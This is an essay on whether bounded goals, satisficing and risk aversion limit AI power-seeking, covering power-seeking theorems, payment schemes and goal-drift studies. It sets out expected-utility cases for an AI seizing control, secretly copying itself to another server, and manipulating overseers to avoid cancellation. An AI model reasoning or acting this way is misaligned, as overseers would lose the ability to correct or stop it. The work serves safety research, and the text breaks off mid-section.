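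A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to each movement the robot makes, at the moment it makes it, and 0 to any other movement. Yet the robot has no plans and no aversion to being switched off.

Even an agent that falls victim to a money pump can be described as maximising expected utility. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may value a banana more than an apple at time 1, a carrot more than a banana at time 2, and an apple more than a carrot at time 3. These preferences aren't circular if an apple at time 1 and an apple at time 3 count as different outcomes. But if outcomes can be distinguished in this way, the prediction that an AI will maximise expected utility doesn't rule out any behaviour.

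*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* offers a good reply. Everything in the universe maximises some utility function of this artificial kind, but modelling a thing as a maximiser is only sometimes useful, and when it is, the thing will seem goal-directed. An observer has to know every twitch beforehand to write down the twitching robot's utility function, so the function doesn't help her predict anything. But if she knows only that Stockfish is trying to win, she can predict that it will probably beat her, even if she can't predict any of its moves.

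Another reply is that training would tend to eliminate circular trading, even though a utility function could reward it. Reinforcement learning usually scores an agent on results, and an agent that trades in circles gets poor results.

Both replies seem right, but they rely on facts about useful models or about training, which the theorem doesn't supply. In a world without chance, the theorem would require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes, and we couldn't infer from that ranking alone that an AI would seek power. Bales concludes that to predict an AI's behaviour, we have to say which utility functions it is likely to have. The evidence might come from present training methods, or from a general argument that successful agents have simple utility functions.

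### One utility function and a small goal

Bales describes a utility function that assigns 1 to every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many. He calls it "broadly scoped" and suggests that an AI with such a function would probably try to survive and gather resources. A narrower function satisfies the axioms equally well. The table compares this AI with one whose utility depends only on winning today's game.

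| Option | Utility if every win counts | Utility if only today's game counts |
|---|---|---|
| Win today and never play again | 1 | 1 |
| Lose today and win 1,000 later games | 1,000 | 0 |
| An even chance of either | 500.5 | 0.5 |

Both programs rank all three options and value the gamble at the average of its two results, so no dealer could trick either one into a series of trades that leaves it worse off. But one would sacrifice today's game for a longer career, while the other values only today's game. The second program might still go to great lengths to make sure it wins today, for the same reason that the broomstick kept pouring. Its values and its uncertainty would lead to that behavior, not its consistency.

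Incomplete preferences don't make an agent's goals bounded. An agent that always wanted more mathematical knowledge and more beautiful buildings would have a use for another planet even if it couldn't rank knowledge against buildings.

### Why a designer might leave options unranked

Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) that designers shouldn't give an AI a single utility function for high-stakes decisions about people's lives, even if they can. His examples include systems that allocate doctors' time, advise courts or control weapons. He cites results in ethics showing that no complete ranking of populations can simultaneously satisfy several principles that most people find compelling.

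The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved the simplest of the results that Eckersley uses. With invented numbers for welfare, it runs as follows:

1. Start with a population of very happy people, each with a welfare of 100. Raise them all to 101, and add a great many people whose lives are just worth living, at 1. This doesn't make things worse, since the original people gain and the new lives are good ones.
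2. Now give everyone a welfare of 2. If enough people were at 1, this is at least as good, because it is equal and helps the worst off.
3. Raise everyone to 3. This is better, because everyone gains.
4. But some very happy population is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If the original population was one of these, it is at least as good as the one at 3.

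Together, the four principles imply that the last population is both better than the original and no better than it, so a complete ranking must break at least one of them.

Eckersley would let the AI leave some of these comparisons unranked. He proves that it has to leave at least two unranked, because if only one were, the other three would settle it by transitivity. Alternatively, the AI could assign probabilities to different rankings. Every ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of breaking each principle add up to at least 100%, and at least one principle has a 25% or greater chance of being broken. With *n* principles in the circle, that 25% becomes 1/*n*.

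An AI that cannot rank two options still needs a way to decide what to do. Eckersley suggests that it could ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or do nothing, but admits that none of these is ideal. If the AI can estimate how likely each option is to be best, it could act only when one is likely enough, and otherwise ask for supervision.

The best answer to Eckersley is probably Yudkowsky's example of a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend. A liver transplant would save one child for $1 million, while $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses would save an expected 100 lives. If the administrator wants to save as many lives as possible and his choices don't fit any consistent price on a life, he could have saved more people by spending the same money differently. Many people are angry at the idea of putting a price on the child's life, but refusing to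 compare the options can mean that fewer people are saved.

This argument is convincing once people agree on what the hospital should count. Yudkowsky acknowledges that it doesn't settle whether one ten-year-old matters as much as five seventy-year-olds. It also doesn't settle how to value people who may never exist. An AI could spend its budget consistently and still refer those questions to someone else.

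Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that a powerful agent will nearly always try to disempower others if it is certain of an open-ended objective, and that an agent with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others threaten a wide range of those objectives. Uncertainty alone seems insufficient to prevent this behaviour, because an agent can average over the rankings it considers possible and maximise the result. If all of them favour having more resources, the average will too.

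### What language models prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' choices fit a utility function. They showed the models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes and asked which outcome each model preferred, repeating the questions and presenting the pairs in both orders. They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility with some random variation around it.

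A utility function fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest, the chance of finding a circular preference fell below 1%. These models also tended to value a lottery at roughly the average value of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When the researchers asked open-ended questions instead, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted values included some that no developer would have chosen, such as valuing people's lives differently depending on their country.

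This is evidence for Yudkowsky's prediction that more capable systems will look more consistent, but it is weaker evidence about completeness, because the models had to pick one of two answers. Suppose a model can't rank the egg against the album and picks whichever comes first. Averaged over both orders, it will pick each half the time, so the researchers' statistical model will rate the two as about equally good. To distinguish a missing preference from indifference, the researchers would have to add a dollar to the egg and see whether the model's choices changed. Answers to short questions also don't show that a model would work to bring about the outcomes it says it prefers.

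In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks many times, including science questions and programming. They divided each model's errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They call variance's share of the total error "incoherence". The errors of a model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would be mostly bias, while those of a model that acted erratically would be mostly variance.

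The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their errors became. The effect of size varied between experiments, but in several, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser step by step. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers expect very capable AI to fail in ways that look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

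However, this measure of incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias contributes 8 units of error and variance 4, incoherence is 33%. If a better model cuts these to 1 and 2, incoherence rises to 67%, although total error has fallen from 12 to 3. Variable errors also don't imply variable goals, since a beginner at chess may lose in a different way every time while always wanting to win.

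The two studies are compatible, because a model can state consistent preferences and still act erratically in a long task, much as Pihlakas and colleagues' models did when they had to balance two quantities.

### Tests that would settle more

A better test of completeness would use Thornley's distinction directly. Researchers could find pairs of options between which a model has no steady preference, improve one option slightly, and check whether the model then consistently chooses it. They could then offer the model a series of real trades during a task, involving something it needs for that task, and see whether it accepts trades that leave it worse off (a money pump), avoids them by remembering what it has turned down, or has no gap to exploit.

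A more important test would compare the same model before and after training that makes it more capable. If the training closed gaps in the model's preferences that hadn't lost it any money, Yudkowsky's view would gain considerable support, and Thornley's design would look fragile. If the model stopped losing money but kept its gaps, Thornley would be right that competence doesn't require a complete ranking. The small language models that Cullen and colleagues deliberately trained to have such a gap would be a natural place to start.

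Neither result would show whether the model's objective was open-ended. To test that, researchers would have to let the model finish a task, leave it with spare time and resources, and watch what it did with them.

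## Does a bounded goal remove the reason to seek power?

An AI that has certainly finished its only task has no use for power, but it may have a use for power while it is still working. Suppose an AI must deliver a bridge design by Friday and cares about nothing else. Its chance of success is 0.99, because a mishap such as a blackout or a manager cancelling the project could stop it. If the AI succeeded in seizing control of everything that could interfere, its chance would rise to 0.9999. If the attempt failed, people would shut the AI down and the task would fail.

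If the seizure works with probability s, trying it gives the AI an expected utility of s × 0.9999, compared with 0.99 for carrying on as before.

- With s = 0.9, trying gives about 0.90, so the seizure is a bad bet.
- With s = 0.99999, trying gives about 0.9999, so it is a good one.

The two options are equal when s is about 0.9901. By contrast, an AI whose payoff grows with its resources, and would be 1,000 times as large after a seizure, would accept both bets and even one with a 1% chance of success. Bounding the goal therefore deters risky seizures, but not ones that are almost certain to succeed.

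How much it deters depends on how well the task is going. The table holds the 0.9999 fixed and varies the chance of success without seizing power.

| Chance of success without seizing control | How often a seizure must work to be worth trying | Most that a seizure could add |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30% | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 0.0009 |

A bounded task is still dangerous if it is hard, because more power would improve the AI's chance of success. An AI that wants only to cure one disease, and has a 30% chance of doing it, has a lot to gain from taking over every laboratory. If the task is easy, the AI would gain so little from more power that almost any drawback or scruple would outweigh it.

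A bounded goal discourages dramatic bids for control more readily than quiet ones, so an AI can still have reason to take smaller steps. Suppose the bridge-designing AI could secretly copy itself to a second server. This would raise its chance of success from 0.99 to 0.995 if no one noticed, but there is a 0.1% risk that someone notices and shuts it down. Its overall chance of success would be 0.999 × 0.995, or about 0.994, which is still higher than 0.99.

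### What "most goals" means

These numbers are for one goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tried to show what happens across goals in general. Its main example is a tiny world in which an agent starts at a fork. The agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can never return to the fork. Each room has two spots past its entrance. In the right room, the agent can stay at either spot or move between them. In the left room, it can stay at only one spot and has to leave the other as soon as it arrives.

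A goal assigns a reward to each of the eight states: the fork, the shutdown state, two entrances and four spots. At every step, the agent collects the reward of the state it is in, with later rewards usually counting for less. The power of a state is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many goals. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of ½, because the agent can't leave and a random reward averages ½. A spot in the right-hand room has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

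The theorem compares parts of the world by the options available in each. The right-hand room offers a copy of everything in the left-hand room, and more. So swapping the rewards of matching states turns any goal that favours going left into one that favours going right. The same reasoning applies when comparing either room with shutdown, which offers fewer options.

Turner and colleagues take any assignment of rewards to states and list every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. "Most goals" means most of these shuffled versions, each counted equally. For example, suppose one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. If the 1 is on the shutdown state, the agent shuts down. If it is on the fork, which the agent is about to leave anyway, the agent has no preference between its options. In the other six versions it enters a room, so the versions that favor a room outnumber those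 that favor shutdown six to one.

Turner and colleagues infer that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. They acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards and that some rearrangements of a reward function are more likely than others.

The six votes for survival include a bounded task. Suppose the 1 is on the entrance to the right-hand room, which the agent passes through once. The agent has to stay on for its first move, but every state after that is worth 0 to it, so it wouldn't object to an off switch in the room. An agent with the 1 on a spot where it can stay would object strongly. Both count as votes for avoiding shutdown, so the theorem doesn't distinguish an agent that needs one more step from one that wants to run forever.

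### Counting when the agent isn't a maximiser

A designer may not escape the theorem by building something less ambitious than a maximiser, because *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends it to satisficers, quantilizers and several other kinds of agent. The paper uses the video game Pac-Man as an example. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. The satisficer in the table picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

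| Agent | Certain to survive | Even chance of death | Certain to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Satisficer | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Averaged over the six assignments, both agents survive two-thirds of the time. So do an agent that picks an outcome at random and one that seeks the lowest utility. This is because any rule that considers only utilities picks each outcome equally often over all the assignments, and two of the three outcomes require Pac-Man to be alive. A modest rule therefore doesn't change how often the agent survives, but it may change how hard the agent tries to survive. In four of the six cases the satisficer finds death acceptable, so it would have no reason to give up anything to avoid the ghost.

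The result for quantilizers also requires the trusted distribution to give every outcome the same probability. Taylor's design relies on a distribution based on what people do, so the theorem is no evidence against that design. Suppose 999 of 1,000 outcomes require taking over a city. Averaged over all the ways of assigning utilities, a quantilizer that starts from equal probabilities will take over the city 99.9% of the time. One that imitates people, who almost never take over cities, will rarely do so unless q is tiny.

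The reason to seek power also depends on whether a goal concerns outcomes or actions. Turner and Tadepalli discuss another game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player begins with five possible actions. Suppose four are fatal and only climbing down the ladder is safe. If the agent's goal concerns what is on the screen 1,000 steps later, most goals require it to survive and leave the first room, because the rest of the game contains far more possible scenes. But when the goal concerns only the agent's first action, most goals lead it to choose a fatal one. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents with goals about actions less worrying but also less useful. This gives some formal support to methods, such as MONA, that score an agent's steps instead of their results.

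Their result depends on people being able to point the same system at many different outcomes. An early learning algorithm called DQN never found its way out of the first room, so no choice of reward could have made it go elsewhere. A later one, Go-Explore, could reach much more of the game, so its designers could direct it to many more places. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be easier to redirect in this way, and so to produce agents that seek power under most settings. This argument depends on the system's generality, so it would also apply to a general system whose every task was bounded.

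### Whether counting predicts anything

Thorstad challenges the use of counting by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of linked states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything either room offers, so the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Anyone who trusts the count should then conclude that developers can make AI safe by adding Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that all those states are much alike, the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

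He also doubts that an agent could easily have had a rearranged version of its goals. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a possible person, but he was never close to being that person. If blackmailing and murdering her are added to his options, most rearrangements favor a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, someone who trains an AI to deliver a bridge design and stop is not choosing its goal at random.

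Both objections are strong reasons not to use the theorem as a forecast, but they don't affect Omohundro's argument that an AI has a reason to resist shutdown. That argument doesn't depend on how many states shutdown consists of. The bridge-designing AI has a reason to stay on because it can't design the bridge if it is shut down.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also assumed that an agent's desires are random, but reached a weaker conclusion than Turner's. Aaron Clark (2026) explains in *The Veto Variable* that Gallow found such an agent is biased, but not guaranteed, to protect its desires and make choices that leave it more choices later. Gallow would not give better than even odds that it promotes its own survival. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options, since there would be fewer other agents to interact with. We can infer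 very little from a slight bias across random desires about an AI with a bounded task, because its desires are not random and the size of its incentive to seek power depends on the task.

### When power is worth a risk

Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of gambles over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers every gamble that another does and more, no expected-utility maximiser can do worse in it. Survival roughly fits, because an agent that stays switched on can usually still choose to do nothing. If a position widens the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might, every maximiser that prefers some outcomes to others will strictly prefer it. Each will also risk disaster to get there, if the risk is small enough.

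This generalizes the bridge calculation, and it covers bounded goals. Tarsney excludes only agents that rank every outcome equally. An AI that cared only about its task would become such an agent once it was certain the task was complete. If it had any doubt, it would still prefer some outcomes to others, which is why the broomstick kept pouring.

Bounded goals do seem to affect which *kind* of power an agent wants. Tarsney proves that nobody can rank all positions by power in a way that predicts the choices of agents about which we know almost nothing. His proof uses two positions. With four possible outcomes, they work like this:

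- In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely.
- In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to ½, and the other three have a chance of ⅙ each.

An agent that is easy to please, with three good outcomes worth 1 and a bad one worth 0, prefers the first position because it can veto the bad outcome. It gets 1 there and ⅚ from the second position. An agent that is hard to please, with one good outcome and three bad ones, prefers the second position because it has more influence there over whether the good outcome happens. It gets ½ there and ⅓ from the first.

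A bounded task is often compatible with almost any future for the rest of the world, so an AI pursuing one may have little use for broad power. The fence-painting robot wants to prevent the few events that would spoil the fence, and a lock on the garden gate would help with that much more than political power would. This is reassuring as long as such limited protections are enough. If people themselves were the main threat to the task, the robot would want the power to veto what they do.

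Tarsney thinks his results are most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most maximisers would find that tempting, unless they could already expect a very desirable outcome without it or would have to risk or give up a great deal to seek it. An agent whose bounded task is going well can already expect such an outcome. In a world more like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power and trying for it is dangerous, he thinks convergence may be of little use in predicting what AI systems will do. A bounded goal is therefore a greater advantage in a world with many rivals and working defences than in one where a single system could overpower all the others without much risk.

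### From useful to catastrophic

Even an agent that wants more power may want only a little. Thorstad, who would not rob a bank for money he could use, separates three claims:

1. Power would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue it.
3. They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

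Thorstad accepts that power is useful and that most people pursue some of it, as he does in wanting his monthly salary. But few people rob banks, and very few try to rule the world, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and Thorstad finds no good argument for it in Turner's theorem, which mostly concerns shutdown. Tarsney adds that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. For example, if several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has complete power over the topping.

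Thorstad describes two ways an AI's values might be bad enough to support the third claim. The AI might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. Or it might give that harm some weight, but could achieve so much of another goal that the gain would outweigh the harm, which he calls "rapid swamping".

A bounded goal is a good defence against swamping. If finishing the bridge design is worth 1, seizing control can add at most 0.0099. An AI that put the harm of seizing control at even 0.01 would leave people alone, however capable it became. For an AI that wanted as many bridges as possible, the gain could grow until it outweighed a harm of 0.01, or of a million. But the bound doesn't stop an AI that gives the harm no weight from seizing control. It also doesn't help much if part of the task is open-ended. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which Thorstad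 discusses, people ask an AI to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs faster. Finding one cure is a bounded goal, but the AI also values every hour it saves because it was asked to work as quickly as possible.

Thorstad doubts that anyone would have to give a superintelligent system such a crude instruction, given how well language models already understand moral objections. Thorstad may be right about their understanding, but the bridge calculation concerns how much weight the AI gives those objections when it acts. An AI can understand an objection perfectly and still give it no weight.

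### Whether supervision is a cost

Drexler, by contrast, thinks the usual instrumental goals would hinder a system that provides a bounded service, as seeking extra resources would in the flood project. His point holds wherever getting extra resources takes more from the task than they add to it, and they can add very little to a task that is already going well. It is weaker where a system can get the resources easily, or where nobody measures what it uses.

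Clark argues that one cost falls even on a modest goal. If people can cancel a task at any time, the expected value of pursuing it is lower by

d = v × L,

where v is the chance that they intervene and L is the loss to the agent's goal if they do. This applies to any goal that requires the agent to keep running for a while, except goals that consist in human welfare, which Clark treats separately. Such an agent would therefore be better off, other things being equal, if people were less likely to use their veto. Clark concedes that Gallow found no general bias towards survival, but replies that his own argument doesn't need one. An agent that must run until Friday to finish its task loses something if people switch it off on Wednesday.

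The agent may not act on this incentive. It can comply, make itself indispensable, try to influence its overseers, or remove them. Clark compares each alternative with complying by calculating

gain = q × Δ − c − p × (d′ − d).

Here q is the chance that the attempt works, Δ is how much of the discount d it would recover, and c is the value given up to make the attempt. The chance that it provokes an intervention is p, and d′ is the loss if that happens.

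Suppose an AI has a task worth 100 and gets nothing if anyone cancels it. A campaign to win over its managers uses resources worth 0.1, has a 50% chance of halving the risk of cancellation, and has a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down. The risk of cancellation might be 2% for a routine task and 40% for a controversial one.

| Task | Discount d | Gain from the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2 | 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 − 0.01 × 98 = −0.58 |
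| Controversial | 40 | 0.5 × 20 − 0.1 − 0.01 × 60 = 9.3 |

Although both tasks are equally bounded, the AI lobbies its managers only in the controversial case. Clark notes that when the discount is small enough, no response is worthwhile. His argument therefore supports Drexler about short tasks that nobody wants to stop. For long or unpopular tasks, it gives a reason to worry, mainly about the AI influencing people, which takes little effort and is hard to detect.

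Clark's argument applies only if the agent expects no benefit from being corrected. If the bridge-designing AI thinks its managers will catch mistakes it would miss, their supervision may raise its chance of success, which would give it a reason to keep them informed and able to intervene. The argument also doesn't cover agents with incomplete preferences, such as the one Thornley proposes. Clark accepts that the argument establishes the direction of an incentive but not its size, so it can't be used to predict what any particular AI will do.

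Clark argues that an AI whose goal is human welfare would have no reason to kill the people it serves, but might still have a reason to manipulate the few who can switch it off. If welfare consists only of pleasant experience, quietly manipulating them does not reduce it. If the goal counts the loss of autonomy, but only for the people manipulated, the loss to a handful of overseers is very small compared with the total welfare of millions. He thinks the argument fails if the goal treats respect for people's autonomy as a rule, or counts an AI's escape from human control as a loss to everyone. Those exceptions cover much of what people ordinarily mean by welfare, but a developer would have to build them into the goal and keep them there during training.

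### Paying an AI to leave things as they are

In the bridge calculation, the AI's chance of success without seizing power determined how safe seizing power had to be. Developers could try to raise the corresponding number for whatever else an AI wants. Redwood Research recommends satisfying an AI's preferences when this costs little, and has a procedure for doing so. Developers look for a payment that the AI likes exactly as much as a gamble with a 99% chance of the inexpensive outcome it wants most and a 1% chance of no payment. They then give it that payment for every task unless they catch it undermining their control, and perhaps add a small bonus for good work.

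An AI that wanted only such things would have little to gain from a takeover. In Redwood's analysis, it would attempt one only if it thought its chance of success was higher than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep providing them. That threshold is about 89% if its confidence is 90%, and about 50% if its confidence is 50%. Dealing honestly with the AI therefore matters as much for safety here as how much the developers provide.

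Redwood compares such preferences to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies make sure they have another way. If a developer leaves an AI's preference for reward unsatisfied and only trains against the cheating it catches, the AI may only learn to cheat more carefully, until it is confident enough to take permanent control of the reward.

There are three ways for the arrangement to fail:

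- The AI may also want something expensive, such as influence over the versions of itself that the company uses for important work.
- It may be very confident that a takeover would succeed, whether or not it is right.
- It may not believe that the developers will keep their promise.

Preferences that are hard to satisfy may be the biggest problem. Redwood considers an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once developers satisfy the easy ones, the ambitious ones would drive its behavior, although the AI could still lose what developers give it if someone caught it misbehaving. A satisfied AI might also become lazy, or do worse work because its training never prepared it for having what it wants. Redwood thinks developers can test for this and perhaps train it away, but the training might make the AI harder to satisfy.

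Finding out what an AI wants is also difficult. Redwood tried a rough version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, offering it a choice between a $50 donation to charity and a gamble on getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model generally denied having preferences. A conversation like this can't show whether it had none or thought that admitting to any would look bad.

### Making an AI averse to risk

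Another proposal is to make an AI dislike gambling for resources, even if it always wants more of them. Suppose an AI is sure to get 99 units of some resource if it cooperates. It could instead try to seize a million units, or a trillion, but would end up with none if it failed. The table shows how likely success must be for the AI to find the attempt worthwhile, under three ways of valuing n units.

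| Utility of n units | To seize a million | To seize a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| n | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 billion |
| √n | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| n/(n + 1) | About 99 in 100 | About 99 in 100 |

Mild risk aversion, as in the second row, helps a little, but a large enough prize outweighs it. In the third row the size of the prize hardly matters, because 99 units already provide 99% of the utility the AI could ever get. This is the function from the paperclip example, so the objective is still open-ended, but the AI treats a dangerous seizure of power almost exactly as the bridge-designing AI does. A goal therefore doesn't have to be bounded to deter risky bids for power, as long as the AI already has most of what it could gain and would lose it by failing.

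But the AI must have something to lose. If the third AI were guaranteed one unit, it would attempt a seizure at even odds, and if it were guaranteed nothing, it would attempt one at any odds. So risk aversion works best when combined with payments like Redwood's.

Caution can also work against the developers. If the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that they will replace it and pay it nothing, cooperating is worth only 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. Seizing power with a 95% chance of success would then be the safer choice, and a cautious AI would take it.

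Training is also difficult. Developers can offer an AI small bets and reward it for declining the risky ones, but they can't safely test the bets that matter most, such as a real chance to take control of the world. An AI that turns down a gamble over $100 might value the first few thousand dollars as the third row describes and larger sums in some other way.

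## Do limits survive self-modification, delegation and further training?

Developers can test an AI's restraint only in situations that are safe to set up, and must then rely on it to last. An AI could lose a limit by changing itself, by handing its work to something that lacks the limit, or through later training meant to make it more capable. Researchers call a design "reflectively stable" if the agent would keep it when free to change itself. A paperclip maximiser is stable in this sense, but it is less clear that modest agents are.

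### A satisficer that can rewrite itself

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong describes a satisficer whose threshold is an expected nine paperclips. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, it is content, and it doesn't keep counting them. But if it can edit its own code, it has an easy way to reach the threshold. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

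expected utility with a maximiser in charge ≥ expected utility with a satisficer in charge.

If the task needs a complicated plan but self-modification is simple, the satisficer may find it easier to become a maximiser and leave the plan to its new self. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers, unless "exceedingly well programmed criteria" forbid every version of this self-modification.

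The inequality shows that a satisficer would not object to becoming a maximiser, not that it would have a reason to become one. If making ten paperclips in the ordinary way also meets the threshold, the satisficer may equally well do that and remain a satisficer.

A commenter on Armstrong's post described a case where an agent can't meet its threshold by staying a satisficer. Sally, whose threshold is an expected 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser.

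Sally has this problem only because she chooses one move at a time. If she chose a whole strategy before the toss, she could decide to turn down the 9 and remain a satisficer. She would then act like a maximiser, but only because her threshold is the best result anyone can achieve. With a threshold of 8.2, either strategy would be good enough. A developer who doesn't want a satisficer to act like a maximiser should therefore set its threshold well below the best achievable result, which is hard to do for a task like curing cancer.

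Having no reason to become a maximiser also gives a satisficer little protection over many jobs. Suppose that in each job there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it happens to pick a plan that turns it into a maximiser. After 1,000 jobs, the chance that it has become one is about 63%, and a maximiser would have no reason to change back.

Another commenter thought that Armstrong had put the limit in the wrong place, because his satisficer still prefers more paperclips but settles for fewer. The commenter compared this to describing an honest man as someone who wants all the money he can get but obeys a law he can suspend whenever he likes. If the agent's goal is itself to make only a moderate number of paperclips, the agent has a reason not to become a paperclip maximiser, which would make too many. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser, but with a bounded utility function.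 He is right, so the agent will protect its limit for the same reason that other maximisers protect their goals. But it may also pursue certainty endlessly, as the broomstick does.

### Handing the work to something else

An agent that can't edit itself may still be able to build or hire a replacement. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a lazy AI that builds a hard-working one, and conclude in *Can we just make it lazy?*, another page of their book's supplement, that "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium". The lazy AI could do this without disliking work, if it found building the other mind about as easy as doing the job. The helper might then keep working long after its maker was satisfied.

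Delegation is the lazy choice only if it takes less effort than doing the task. For a robot with one fence to paint, designing a new mind is far more work than painting. But a language-model agent may be able to start another copy of itself with a one-line instruction, which takes no great intelligence, and it could carelessly leave its own budget out of that instruction.

One reply is that the limit can also cover whatever the agent builds. Arbital requires this of a safe genie. If someone presses the abort button while the AI is building tiny machines, the machines must stop too. But such a limit is hard to write. "Build nothing that tries harder than you do" requires a way to measure how hard something tries. A ban on building maximisers would rule out even a harmless program that finds the shortest route to the paint shop. A ban on building programs wouldn't stop the agent from hiring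 a contractor and offering a large bonus.

A designer could penalise the helper's effort as if it were the robot's own, as one might for the broomstick, but this works only for effort that somebody records. Arbital also suggests that an agent should prefer plans that people can convert at any time into ones with little further impact. That would rule out a helper that nobody could recall, but it requires a sound definition of impact.

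A reply posted under Arbital's entry proposes treating most of these problems as learning problems. People would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn to avoid them. Yudkowsky worries that the tests would leave out the situations that matter most, so nobody would find out who was right until a mistake could be disastrous. The same discussion includes a story about a robot that had learned to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. The robot held the block where it *looked* to the cameras as if it were in the slot, though it was far away. Its developers fixed the problem by also giving the robot its joint positions. An AI that learned from examples not to start unlimited helpers might similarly learn only to avoid starting those its reviewers would notice.

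People can also prevent the agent from building anything, as in the division of roles that Drexler describes in AI Prospects. An agent that can't start programs, rent servers or pay anyone can't delegate to a system that would pursue the task harder, even if its own goals would allow that. For systems that can't bypass their permissions, this seems the safest of these replies, because it doesn't depend on the agent's goals. But it also makes an agent much less useful on large projects.

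### A frozen model with a growing record

Freezing a model before release prevents the most direct kind of self-modification. Drexler writes that "a frozen model is stable". But a model's behavior also depends on the text it reads, including its instructions, its notes and the record of its earlier actions, and these keep changing.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one test, the main goal was to reduce portfolio companies' carbon emissions, but the model first had to make profits until the fund reached a set value. This comes close to testing whether an agent stops when it has enough. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the main goal after only 16 rounds of making profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, never bought the wrong shares in 240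 runs, although in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few it already held. Overall, the models failed to undo earlier choices more often than they made new bad ones.

The researchers then varied the record to find the cause. When they replaced the profit-making period with one long, meaningless message, the models drifted much less. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with gibberish, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that models imitate their own record, as Pihlakas and colleagues also suspected, but most of the correlations were too weak to confirm this.

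Newer models drift less, but some still drift when they take over from a model that has already done so. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave seven newer models the goal of maximising profits and sent them news and messages urging them to care about emissions. The models hardly drifted over 30 rounds. But when some of them took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, they continued in its direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. In some runs, models put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. A clearer instruction about existing holdings solved the problem for GPT-5-mini, so part of the apparent drift may be confusion about the task. The finding still matters for delegation, because an agent that takes over unfinished work may also continue the previous agent's drift.

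An agent's own notes can also make it refuse fewer harmful requests, even when the underlying model doesn't change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent summarised useful strategies from its own work over three rounds. With these notes in its context, it refused 54.4% of harmful requests, down from 99.4%.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested a habit learned in training. They trained versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool on hard mathematics problems, then gave them easy problems that were more efficient to solve without the tool. The table shows what happened on hard problems. DPO and GRPO are training methods.

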